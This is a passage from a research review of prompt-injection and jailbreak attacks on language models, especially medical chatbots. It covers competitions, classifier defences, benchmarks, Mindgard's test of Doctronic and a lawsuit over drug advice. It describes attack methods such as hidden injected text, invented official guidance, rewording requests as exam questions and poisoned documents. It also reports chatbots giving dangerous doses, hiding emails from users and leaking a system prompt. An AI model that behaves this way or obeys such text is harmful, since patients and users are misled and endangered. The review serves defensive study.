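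*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another competition, which the security company Gray Swan organised with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants used indirect prompt injection against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. One successful attack used a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

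Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the far higher ones reported by Nasr and colleagues, because Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by the number of individual attempts, whereas the automated attacks in the earlier study could make many attempts at each test case.

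The competition's attack success rate depends on what is counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they made only 67,634 submissions, so 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The failure rate by model was 100%, because every model was successfully attacked at least once.

At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 39%. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the real chance was probably higher for them and lower for most participants.

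The rules also favoured the attackers in some ways, since the attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, but a real attacker might be able to continue the conversation and adapt to the replies.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in that competition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held further rounds throughout 2026, including one in August. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user took several messages to get an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records.

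### What classifiers have added

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were not among the 12 defences, have a better record. The first version added 23% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs, including a rebuilt version of the original, by offering rewards to people who could break them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

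| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a more accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
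| A probe of the model's internal state, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the final design adds almost no computation because it applies a simple formula to the internal state, which the model computes anyway. It passed about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the full classifier. On a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier exchanges with attackers, the attack success rate against a probe working alone was about 1.4%. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

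The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify. The improvement in security from the first design to the final one is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final design were no more secure than the first, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent. The questions and rewards also changed partway through the programme.

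Honest users are rarely refused. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million ordinary messages a day would refuse about 500 of them. However, the improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% mentioned earlier overstates the newest design's advantage, because the rebuilt version of the original design already refused only 0.073%.

Anthropic employees wrote the paper and designed the tests, so the results warrant some caution. They do report that expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

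### What developers report about their 2026 models

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing the tests they ran on it. The results below are all self-reported and come from system cards and similar company publications from 2026.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If every reply other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and later checks. OpenAI explains in a separate safety overview that it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carried out new automated attacks. The reruns can show that old weaknesses have not returned, but they have the usual limits of a fixed test set.

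Anthropic reports more mixed results for Claude Sonnet 5. In tests with the company's programming tool, the model refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones. It was slightly easier than Sonnet 4.6 to mislead with a harmful system prompt or by supplying the opening of its reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had already introduced new and harder safeguard tests. Harder tests are more informative once models pass the old tests easily, but they make it difficult to compare a new model with earlier models.

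Results from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company describes its safeguards in its own terms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, notes that a company usually compares a new model with its own previous version. This comparison can show whether the model has improved, but not whether it is more secure than a competitor's. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks against models from four companies.

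### Does every safeguard fail in the end?

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the FAR.AI tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together, using requests in five areas: explosives, hacking, chemical weapons, biological weapons, and radiological or nuclear weapons. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

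Of the random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts did much better: of their 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their tools at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one by this method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

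The two clean results are good evidence of resistance to easy, widely available attacks. But if the random combinations behaved like independent tries, zero successes in 1,000 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

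People with more time and skill have usually bypassed these refusals. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's red team took about six hours to bypass the safeguards of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking advice, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

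This record supports the view that every current safeguard can be broken, but it can't prove that view for systems nobody has broken yet. No test could refute the claim that a safeguard will fail "eventually", because an attacker who has failed so far might still succeed with more time. It is more useful for an operator to know how long an attack takes and who can carry it out.

Safeguards have become harder to bypass in some areas. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the older system's safeguards with a publicly known method. Bypassing the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

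The comparison involves only two systems, and biology is one of the areas that companies protect most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Timm and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they compared two versions of Grok. Their experts had 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many weaknesses as the older one, or more, in each of the other four areas.

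Models do not automatically become more secure as they become more capable. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building and testing it.

Measures of effort are also limited, because they record only how long it takes to find an attack for the first time. Once an attack is published, other people can copy it in a few minutes until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

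### Whether the protection extends to medical advice

A chatbot that resists requests for weapons may also be somewhat harder to trick on medical subjects. If it learned in training to ignore false claims of authority, it may ignore them whatever the user asks for. The hierarchy training described earlier improved resistance to jailbreaks that were not in the training data, which suggests that this kind of learning can carry over.

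AISI gives stronger reasons to expect the protection to be incomplete. It explains that companies may build a monitoring model for a single category of harmful request, which leaves other categories easier to attack, and that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. In medicine, nearly every question about a drug dose is legitimate, so blocking such questions would inconvenience many people. AISI also found that protection could be patchy within a single category, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

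Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards in weapons and hacking, where companies have worked hardest, is probably weak in other areas too. That is reasonable, but strong safeguards in those areas do not imply strong safeguards elsewhere. Claude Fable 5's clean result in the five areas they tested is little evidence of whether it would recommend twice the right dose of lisinopril.

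The thresholds used in weapons tests are also unsuitable for medicine. Somebody trying to build a weapon needs several detailed and correct answers, so it makes sense for Anthropic to concentrate on attacks that get past most of its eight questions. An attack that worked on only one of the eight would not count as a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's tests, but the same success rate on questions about doses could be serious, because one wrong number can harm a patient.

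When a jailbreak makes a model less competent, the effect on safety is also opposite in the two fields. A would-be weapon maker gets less help with chemistry, but a patient who used the jailbreak to get around a dosing rule may get a wrong answer to a question the model was not supposed to answer at all.

The calculation for repeated tries also applies to the many patients who will never attack the chatbot. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one out of 10,000 ordinary conversations, the chance of at least one such answer in 10,000 independent conversations is again about 63%. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for an attacker, because most patients don't know what the others have typed. The assumption can still fail if many patients phrase a question the same way and the model misinterprets that wording every time.

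## Laboratory tests with medical questions and drug doses

### Hidden text in a patient's message

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether hidden text could make a chatbot recommend a dangerous treatment. They scripted 12 conversations in which a patient describes a complaint to a chatbot, asks for treatment and later asks whether the treatment is safe. When the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' program added text to the patient's message. Some of this text used the patient's details to make an unsuitable treatment look reasonable, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the chatbot's next reply recommended the unsafe treatment.

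The researchers ran each conversation three times on each of three small, cheap models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), then repeated the set without the hidden text. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4%. Without the hidden text, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in 4 of 108, or 3.7%. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, including all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model still recommended the treatment two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

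Five clinicians rated how harmful each recommendation could be. The treatments ranged from thalidomide in pregnancy to red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for high blood pressure. Red ginseng accounts for 45 of the 102 successes, so the 94.4% success rate doesn't measure how often the advice was life-threatening. For the most harmful category, the paper gives 33 successes in 36 conversations, or 91.7%. But it lists five scenarios in that category, or 45 conversations, and only three of those failed. The paper's figures for its two highest categories seem to be swapped, and the correct figure for the most harmful one is probably 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

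In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide conversation on three leading models. This time, code in the patient's browser added the hidden text to her first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None did so without the hidden text. Five runs of one conversation show that the attack is possible, but are too few to show how often it works. A model that recommends thalidomide in 60% of runs would still do so in all five about 8% of the time.

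This kind of attacker needs control of something between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension. An extension that can rewrite the patient's messages can often also rewrite the replies she sees, in which case the attacker doesn't need to fool the model. The results are more worrying for systems where the model reads records or web pages that outsiders can edit.

### A broken rule, wrong advice and harm

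A medical chatbot can break a rule, give clinically wrong advice or cause harm, and studies often treat these as one outcome. Suppose an operator forbids its chatbot to name doses, and a patient who has been prescribed 20 mg of lisinopril once a day asks how much to take. If the chatbot tells her to take 20 mg once a day, it breaks the rule, but the advice matches her prescription. If a chatbot without that rule tells her to take 40 mg when her blood pressure is already low, the advice is wrong but breaks no rule. Whether the wrong advice harms her depends on whether she follows it and what happens afterwards.

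The attack studies described here involved no patients, so they did not measure actual harm. Lee, Jun and colleagues counted clinically wrong recommendations and had clinicians estimate how harmful these could be.

Models also give wrong advice when nobody is attacking them. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real consultation cases that found potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases. An attack study therefore needs a control group, like the 108 conversations without hidden text, to show how much of the bad advice the attack caused.

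### Instructions in the question and in retrieved documents

The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*; Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a public collection of test cases that grades answers by severity. In direct attacks, the user's question contains the attacker's instructions. In indirect attacks, the chatbot has retrieved a document, such as a guideline update, that somebody has poisoned with false advice. The poisoned document is already in the model's input when the test begins, so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard it is to get one there.

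A language model grades each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). The researchers report the share of attacked cases with a grade of at least 2, meaning moderate, and the share with a grade of at least 3, meaning serious. They call the second figure the clinical harm event rate:

*CHER₃ = (attacked cases graded 3 or 4) / (all attacked cases)*.

The "events" are answers, and nobody acted on them.

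The tests covered 13 open models, each with 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. Without any defence, direct attacks led to serious or critical answers in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Indirect attacks, which used poisoned documents, did so in 2% to 64%. The rate for indirect attacks can be much higher when moderately harmful answers are also counted. Qwen-2.5-32B gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59% of indirect cases, but serious or critical ones in only 2%.

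The direct instructions and poisoned documents in the two sets were tested with different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that poisoned documents are less dangerous. The direct attacks all concern medication or emergencies, where a wrong answer is more likely to be serious, while the indirect ones concern general information and research evidence. The full collection also has little on drug doses, since only 44 of its 644 direct attacks are about medication.

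The absolute rates depend heavily on the grader. The software could not read the output of the main grader, Qwen-2.5-72B, in 27% of cases, and the researchers counted those answers as unsafe. For direct attacks without a defence, between 50% and 88% of each model's answers were rated serious or worse by the main grader. When the researchers used a smaller model from the same family as the grader, the range was 0% to 38%, and with Mixtral-8x7B it was 2% or less. Two physicians who read 300 answers agreed with each other 97% of the time on whether an answer was serious. Lee, Jang and Choi note that this agreement shows the physicians were consistent but does not validate the automatic grader.

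Two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were added in July 2026. Direct attacks got seriously harmful answers from GPT-5.5 in 63% of cases and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 70%. Poisoned documents got none from either model. The grader classed 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers to the poisoned documents as refusals, yet 26 of the 64 counted as at least moderately harmful. At least 14 answers therefore counted as both, which is another reason to treat the moderate category with caution.

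One of the benchmark's simple defences uses a small model to rewrite the user's message to try to remove the attacker's instructions. It reduced the rate of serious answers to direct attacks from 66% to 51% for Qwen-2.5-72B. But with Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting turned 14 safe answers into harmful ones because it removed the clinical details and left the attacker's instruction in place.

### When a patient rewords the question

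Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, tested whether rewording a request could get past the safety rules of a small open model that Google adapted for medicine. Google's documentation rules out certain uses of the model, and Buskila turned these into five forbidden behaviours: naming a specific dose, giving a definite diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, saying whether two drugs are safe together, and advising somebody to skip emergency care.

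A program generated 50 questions for each behaviour by filling templates with drugs, conditions and types of patient. Buskila put each question to the model in six wordings, three times each, for 4,500 answers. One wording was the plain question, one repeated it, one presented it as an exam question, one claimed that a doctor had already given some unsafe advice, and two added a forceful command. Another language model graded the answers and counted any that contained the forbidden content as failures, even if they included a disclaimer.

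| Forbidden behaviour | Plain question | Repeated question | Exam question | Doctor's supposed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a drug combination | 87.3% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 50.7% |
| Definite diagnosis | 32.9% | 48.7% | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| Specific dose | 17.3% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| Prescribing a treatment | 5.3% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Advice to skip emergency care | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 25.3% |
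| All five | 29.0% | 37.3% | 53.1% | 43.7% |

The two commands to ignore the rules produced failures in 32% and 33% of cases, and neither difference from the plain question was statistically significant. An operator who blocked only such commands would miss the more effective wordings. The supposed advice from a doctor made the model much more likely to prescribe but less likely to rule on drug combinations, perhaps because this wording also asked the model whether it agreed with the doctor.

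The failure rate counts every failed answer equally, regardless of how harmful it could be. When asked about taking ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with the blood thinner warfarin, the model replied that the combination was generally not safe without consulting a doctor. This advice is sound, but it counts as a failure because the model judged whether the combination was safe. When asked in the exam wording for a baby's dose of warfarin, the model gave an amount per kilogram and then a daily total. This also counts as one failure, although for a baby weighing 8 kg the total is about 600 times the amount from the model's own formula.

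There is still a good case for treating any specific dose as a failure. If the model hasn't seen the patient's record, even a correct dose is partly luck. The patient usually can't tell a right number from a wrong one and can act on it despite a disclaimer. It is also easier to grade whether an answer gives a specific dose than whether it is medically correct.

The test does not measure over-refusal, so a model could score perfectly while leaving a patient without a warning she needed. Buskila accepts that the rate measures whether the model follows the policy, not how often it causes harm. A better study would report how often the model named a dose and, separately, how often a pharmacist judged that dose wrong for the patient described.

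Buskila tested one model with about 4 billion parameters, running on an Apple computer with default settings. Google's list of prohibited uses did not reliably control what this model did. A larger model might do better, and so might the same model inside a product with a careful system prompt, a classifier and a dose check. But Buskila tried only wordings that an ordinary user might think of, so a skilled attacker could probably have got more forbidden answers from the same model.

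Buskila also compared three graders: the language model, a program that searches for set patterns, and a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. All three agreed on only 36% of the answers. Their failure rates for the exam wording were 53%, 33% and 10%, respectively. Buskila argues that the ranking of the wordings is stable even if the rates are not. This holds for the exam wording, which ranks first or second with every grader. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because the pattern-matching program ranked one of the commands second and the doctor's supposed advice last.

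### False claims made in good faith

A patient may tell a chatbot that her doctor approved a higher dose because she misremembered the appointment or believed something she read online, not because she is trying to bypass its safety rules. In studies that Hauke and colleagues cite, models elaborated on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how false claims affect newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added a false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each. An attack succeeded if a model answered the original question correctly but the altered one incorrectly. Across 11 configurations of seven models, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%.

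Models that answered more of the original medical questions correctly were not reliably harder to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, answered 83.5% of them correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 81.3%, but the false sentence misled Gemini in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 36%.

How often a false claim misled the model depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. Claims that appeared to come from a guideline or another official document succeeded 69.5% of the time, and plain statements with no source succeeded 65.2% of the time. When the same kinds of claim appeared as the patient's own belief, the rate was 18.5%. This is fairly reassuring for honest patients, although the model still lost nearly one correct answer in five to false beliefs. But if a chatbot records a patient's mistaken belief as fact in clinical notes, the belief may be much more likely to mislead the next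 model that reads them.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 cases in which models had seen a false claim. In 75 of them the answer was wrong, and in 34 of those the panel judged that the claim had clearly influenced the answer and that the answer could cause serious harm. Wrong answers made up most of the sample, so 38% (34 of 89) is not the rate of potential serious harm among all answers. The review shows that wrong answers vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

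Zhou and colleagues also tried two remedies. Warning the model in the prompt that the added information might be false lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points. On a set of especially hard questions, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool lowered the rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, but a smaller Gemini model with the same tool still failed in 40.7% of cases.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but patients don't usually give a chatbot a list of possible answers. *MedRedFlag* (2026) instead uses real patients' questions that contain false assumptions, and has GPT-5 check whether an answer addresses each assumption. This can catch an accurate answer that doesn't correct the patient's mistake.

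A chatbot can also be too sceptical. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found, using general questions, that a weak fact-checking step rejects too many assumptions because it cannot prove them. A chatbot with such a step might dispute a true statement that a doctor doubled a patient's dose last week.

### Finding the text that changed the answer

Reading a chatbot's answer may not reveal that someone has manipulated it. Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images that they gave to Google's Gemma-3-27B. Some instructions made the model leave out a patient's disease, and two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of these omissions. Other instructions made it recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. The most effective version did so in all 50 cases, and a program that read the answers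 flagged none of them. Nifedipine is an ordinary drug and may have suited some of these patients, but an outsider had chosen it.

The researchers also used a second model to translate Gemma's internal state into plain language. For one type of instruction to omit a disease, an automatic reader of these translations flagged 49 of 50 manipulated cases, compared with 2 of 50 from the answers alone. For the most effective nifedipine attack, it flagged only 7 of 50. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which an operator using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

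Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, study false claims placed in the patient's record instead. They used multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model act as different specialists, discuss a case and reach a joint decision. To test whether the discussion would expose a false claim, they took 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and added one passage to the end of each case. Of the eight kinds of passage they tried, two gave the model instructions and six tried to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

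The table gives the average success rate over all eight kinds. MDAgents and MedAgents are the multi-agent systems, and the last column shows the researchers' own defence.

| System | No defence | Best existing defence | Check of clinical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
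| Single model, Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

When the specialists were Llama models, discussion made the system easier to attack. All the specialists read the same record, so one false passage can mislead most of them at once. Most of the specialists in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one case in five without an attack, and in almost two thirds of cases with an injected passage. In those attacked cases, the wrong answer they agreed on was nearly always the attacker's.

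The defence is based on another of the researchers' findings. When a model had followed an injected passage, they asked the same model separately whether the patient's findings supported that passage. In 84% to 89% of cases it said no. The defence turns this into a routine that runs after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a clinical judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
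2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgements supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model tests each judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

In one example, a newborn exposed to HIV needs the preventive drug zidovudine. An injected note claims that specialists recommend only reassurance, and the system follows it. The check deletes the note because it conflicts with the findings about the baby, and the system then recommends zidovudine.

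When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy on MedQA by at most 0.4 percentage points. On three parts of MedMisBench, it cut attack success to about 5% or less. The researchers also tested it on a medical model, MedGemma-27B, in 100 cases. It helped less with MPIB's poisoned documents, which call for written recommendations. There, the share of answers from MDAgents with Qwen that were at least moderately harmful fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. All these tests used open models and public test questions, which are shorter and tidier than real patient records.

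Attackers who adapt still succeed fairly often. When a program could rewrite its passage up to five times in response to the system's answer, it succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The low success rates apply to attacks written in advance, as with the general-purpose defences.

The defence can also delete true information. When the researchers added a correct note to the hardest set of questions, accuracy for the single Qwen model rose from 37% to 83%. With the defence, it reached only 52%, because the checking model rejected true judgements that it lacked the information to confirm. In practice, the defence could delete a specialist's advice in an unusual case, where that advice is most useful.

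False findings are outside the defence's scope, which matters for drug doses because the first step treats the drugs a patient already takes as findings. If somebody changes her record to show lisinopril at 40 mg instead of 20 mg, the defence uses the false dose as evidence to test other statements. Sakib and colleagues say that somebody has to catch such changes at the data source.

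## Failures reported from chatbots in public use

Most of the medical studies described so far tested a model by itself, without the protections a company adds to its product. People outside the laboratories have also reported dangerous drug advice from finished products, including one from Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah.

### Mindgard's test of Doctronic's public chatbot

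Doctronic, a New York company, runs an online clinic in all 50 US states. It offers a chatbot to the public and, separately, runs the Utah renewal system. In January 2026, shortly after the Utah pilot began, researchers at the London company Mindgard tested the public chatbot. Mindgard sells tools for finding security weaknesses in AI systems, so a striking result helps it advertise. But Doctronic accepts that the researchers got its chatbot to generate unsafe text, and disputes only how much that matters.

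The chatbot accepted invented official guidance as real. It then gave the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, as 30 mg every 12 hours, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the first report of the findings. That is three times the usual dose for most adults and could be dangerous for someone new to opioids, though some patients who are used to them properly take that much. The chatbot also classed methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic" and accepted the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* adds that the researchers got it to reveal parts of its system prompt and to give instructions for illegal drugs.

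Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that he wasn't particularly surprised. He blames language models' general inability to reliably separate data from instructions. The result also fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that false medical claims mislead models most often when they seem to come from an official document. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that such targets were among the easiest he had ever broken, though an attack success rate would be more informative than his impression.

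By Mindgard's account, it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January that the issue was resolved. On 27 January Mindgard wrote back that the flaws were still there and that it planned to disclose them publicly. The support team closed the ticket again on 29 January. Mindgard published its report in March, and the researchers told Axios that the flaws remained. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company takes security research seriously, welcomes responsible disclosure and regularly runs attacks on its own systems.

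### Doctronic's reply and Mindgard's answer

Pavelle's main argument is that unsafe text from a chatbot "doesn't authorize a prescription". He told MedCity News that the manipulation lasted for one session and did not change how the system worked for anyone else. He told Axios that, nationwide, a licensed physician reviews any prescription before it is authorised. He said all Doctronic programmes, including Utah's, exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. He said this exclusion applies whatever appears in a conversation or a generated note. He also described the Utah system as "structurally different", with its own checks on drugs and doses.

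Pavelle is right that unsafe advice is not a prescription, though it can still harm somebody who already has the drug at home. Excluding controlled drugs deals with the OxyContin example but not with wrong doses of the drugs the Utah system handles. Pavelle believes the chatbot cannot change a prescription. He said "you never know" about people trying to get improper doses of permitted drugs, but doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", which lower cholesterol. That is a fair point about people who want drugs to sell, but it does not apply to a patient who misremembers her dose.

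Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, cited a "guardian", an additional AI layer that monitors conversations and can intervene if something seems unsafe. If the guardian was running on the public chatbot in January, it did not prevent Mindgard's results.

Mindgard's researchers replied that weaknesses in the underlying system could still be dangerous if the guardrails around it failed. If the renewal system uses a similar model, someone could presumably mislead that model in the same way, and only the checks outside it would then protect patients.

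Axios reports that a malicious user could also manipulate the medical summaries or refill recommendations produced in a session. A saved summary outlasts the session and could influence the physician who authorises the prescription. A physician would probably notice a tripled dose of OxyContin, but might well miss a lisinopril dose doubled to 40 mg, because that is an ordinary dose.

### What the test left unknown

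Mindgard did not attack the renewal system. Pavelle said the system would reject similar prompts, while Garraghan replied that Mindgard "would not be able to prove or disprove" that a separate version of the chatbot existed. *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), a commentary in The Next Web, calls the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems right.

The test therefore leaves open whether the two products share a model, whether invented guidance could affect what the renewal system's model writes, whether the other checks would stop a wrong order, and whether a reviewing physician would notice one. Doctronic could answer most of these questions by letting an outside team attack the renewal system using an invented patient, with the link to pharmacies switched off.

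The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilot, considered Mindgard's report. In a status update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office concludes that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". It adds that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. However, the conclusion about typical users does not cover attackers, and the hard stops do not limit the doses of drugs that are not controlled.

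### A death in California

In other cases, the reported harm comes from advice alone. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died at his home in San Jose on 31 May 2025. The toxicology report attributed his death to a combination of alcohol, the anti-anxiety drug Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his ChatGPT logs to SFGATE, which reviewed 18 months of them for *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). The toxicology report and the logs are the strongest evidence in the case, although the public has mostly seen excerpts that journalists and lawyers chose.

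In November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom to take, and it refused to answer. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT told him he could not. But when he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it suggested a type of cannabis and an upper limit for the Xanax. In Buskila's tests of MedGemma, ordinary rewording was also enough to get a forbidden answer.

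On 17 May 2025 someone using Nelson's account, apparently a friend, wrote that he had taken an enormous number of Xanax tablets the night before. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next 10 hours its advice got worse, and it told him how to lower his tolerance so that Xanax would affect him more strongly. Later he reported blurred vision, apparently after mixing Xanax with kratom, and asked not to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but said the blurring was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he could not have answered that question without discussing the dangers.

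Just after midnight on the day he died, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a small amount of Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then recommended a dose if his symptoms felt intense. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom. Nelson did not follow the advice about alcohol. His blood alcohol level was 0.125%, about one and a half times the legal limit for driving in California. He may also have taken 7-OH, a much stronger drug related to kratom.

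In May 2026 Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in a California court. Their filing blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). They claim that ChatGPT refused Nelson's drug questions before that launch, and that GPT-4o answered them with the authority of a doctor. They also accuse OpenAI of skipping necessary safety tests. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the claims include wrongful death and practising medicine without authorisation. The parents have not yet proved these allegations in court.

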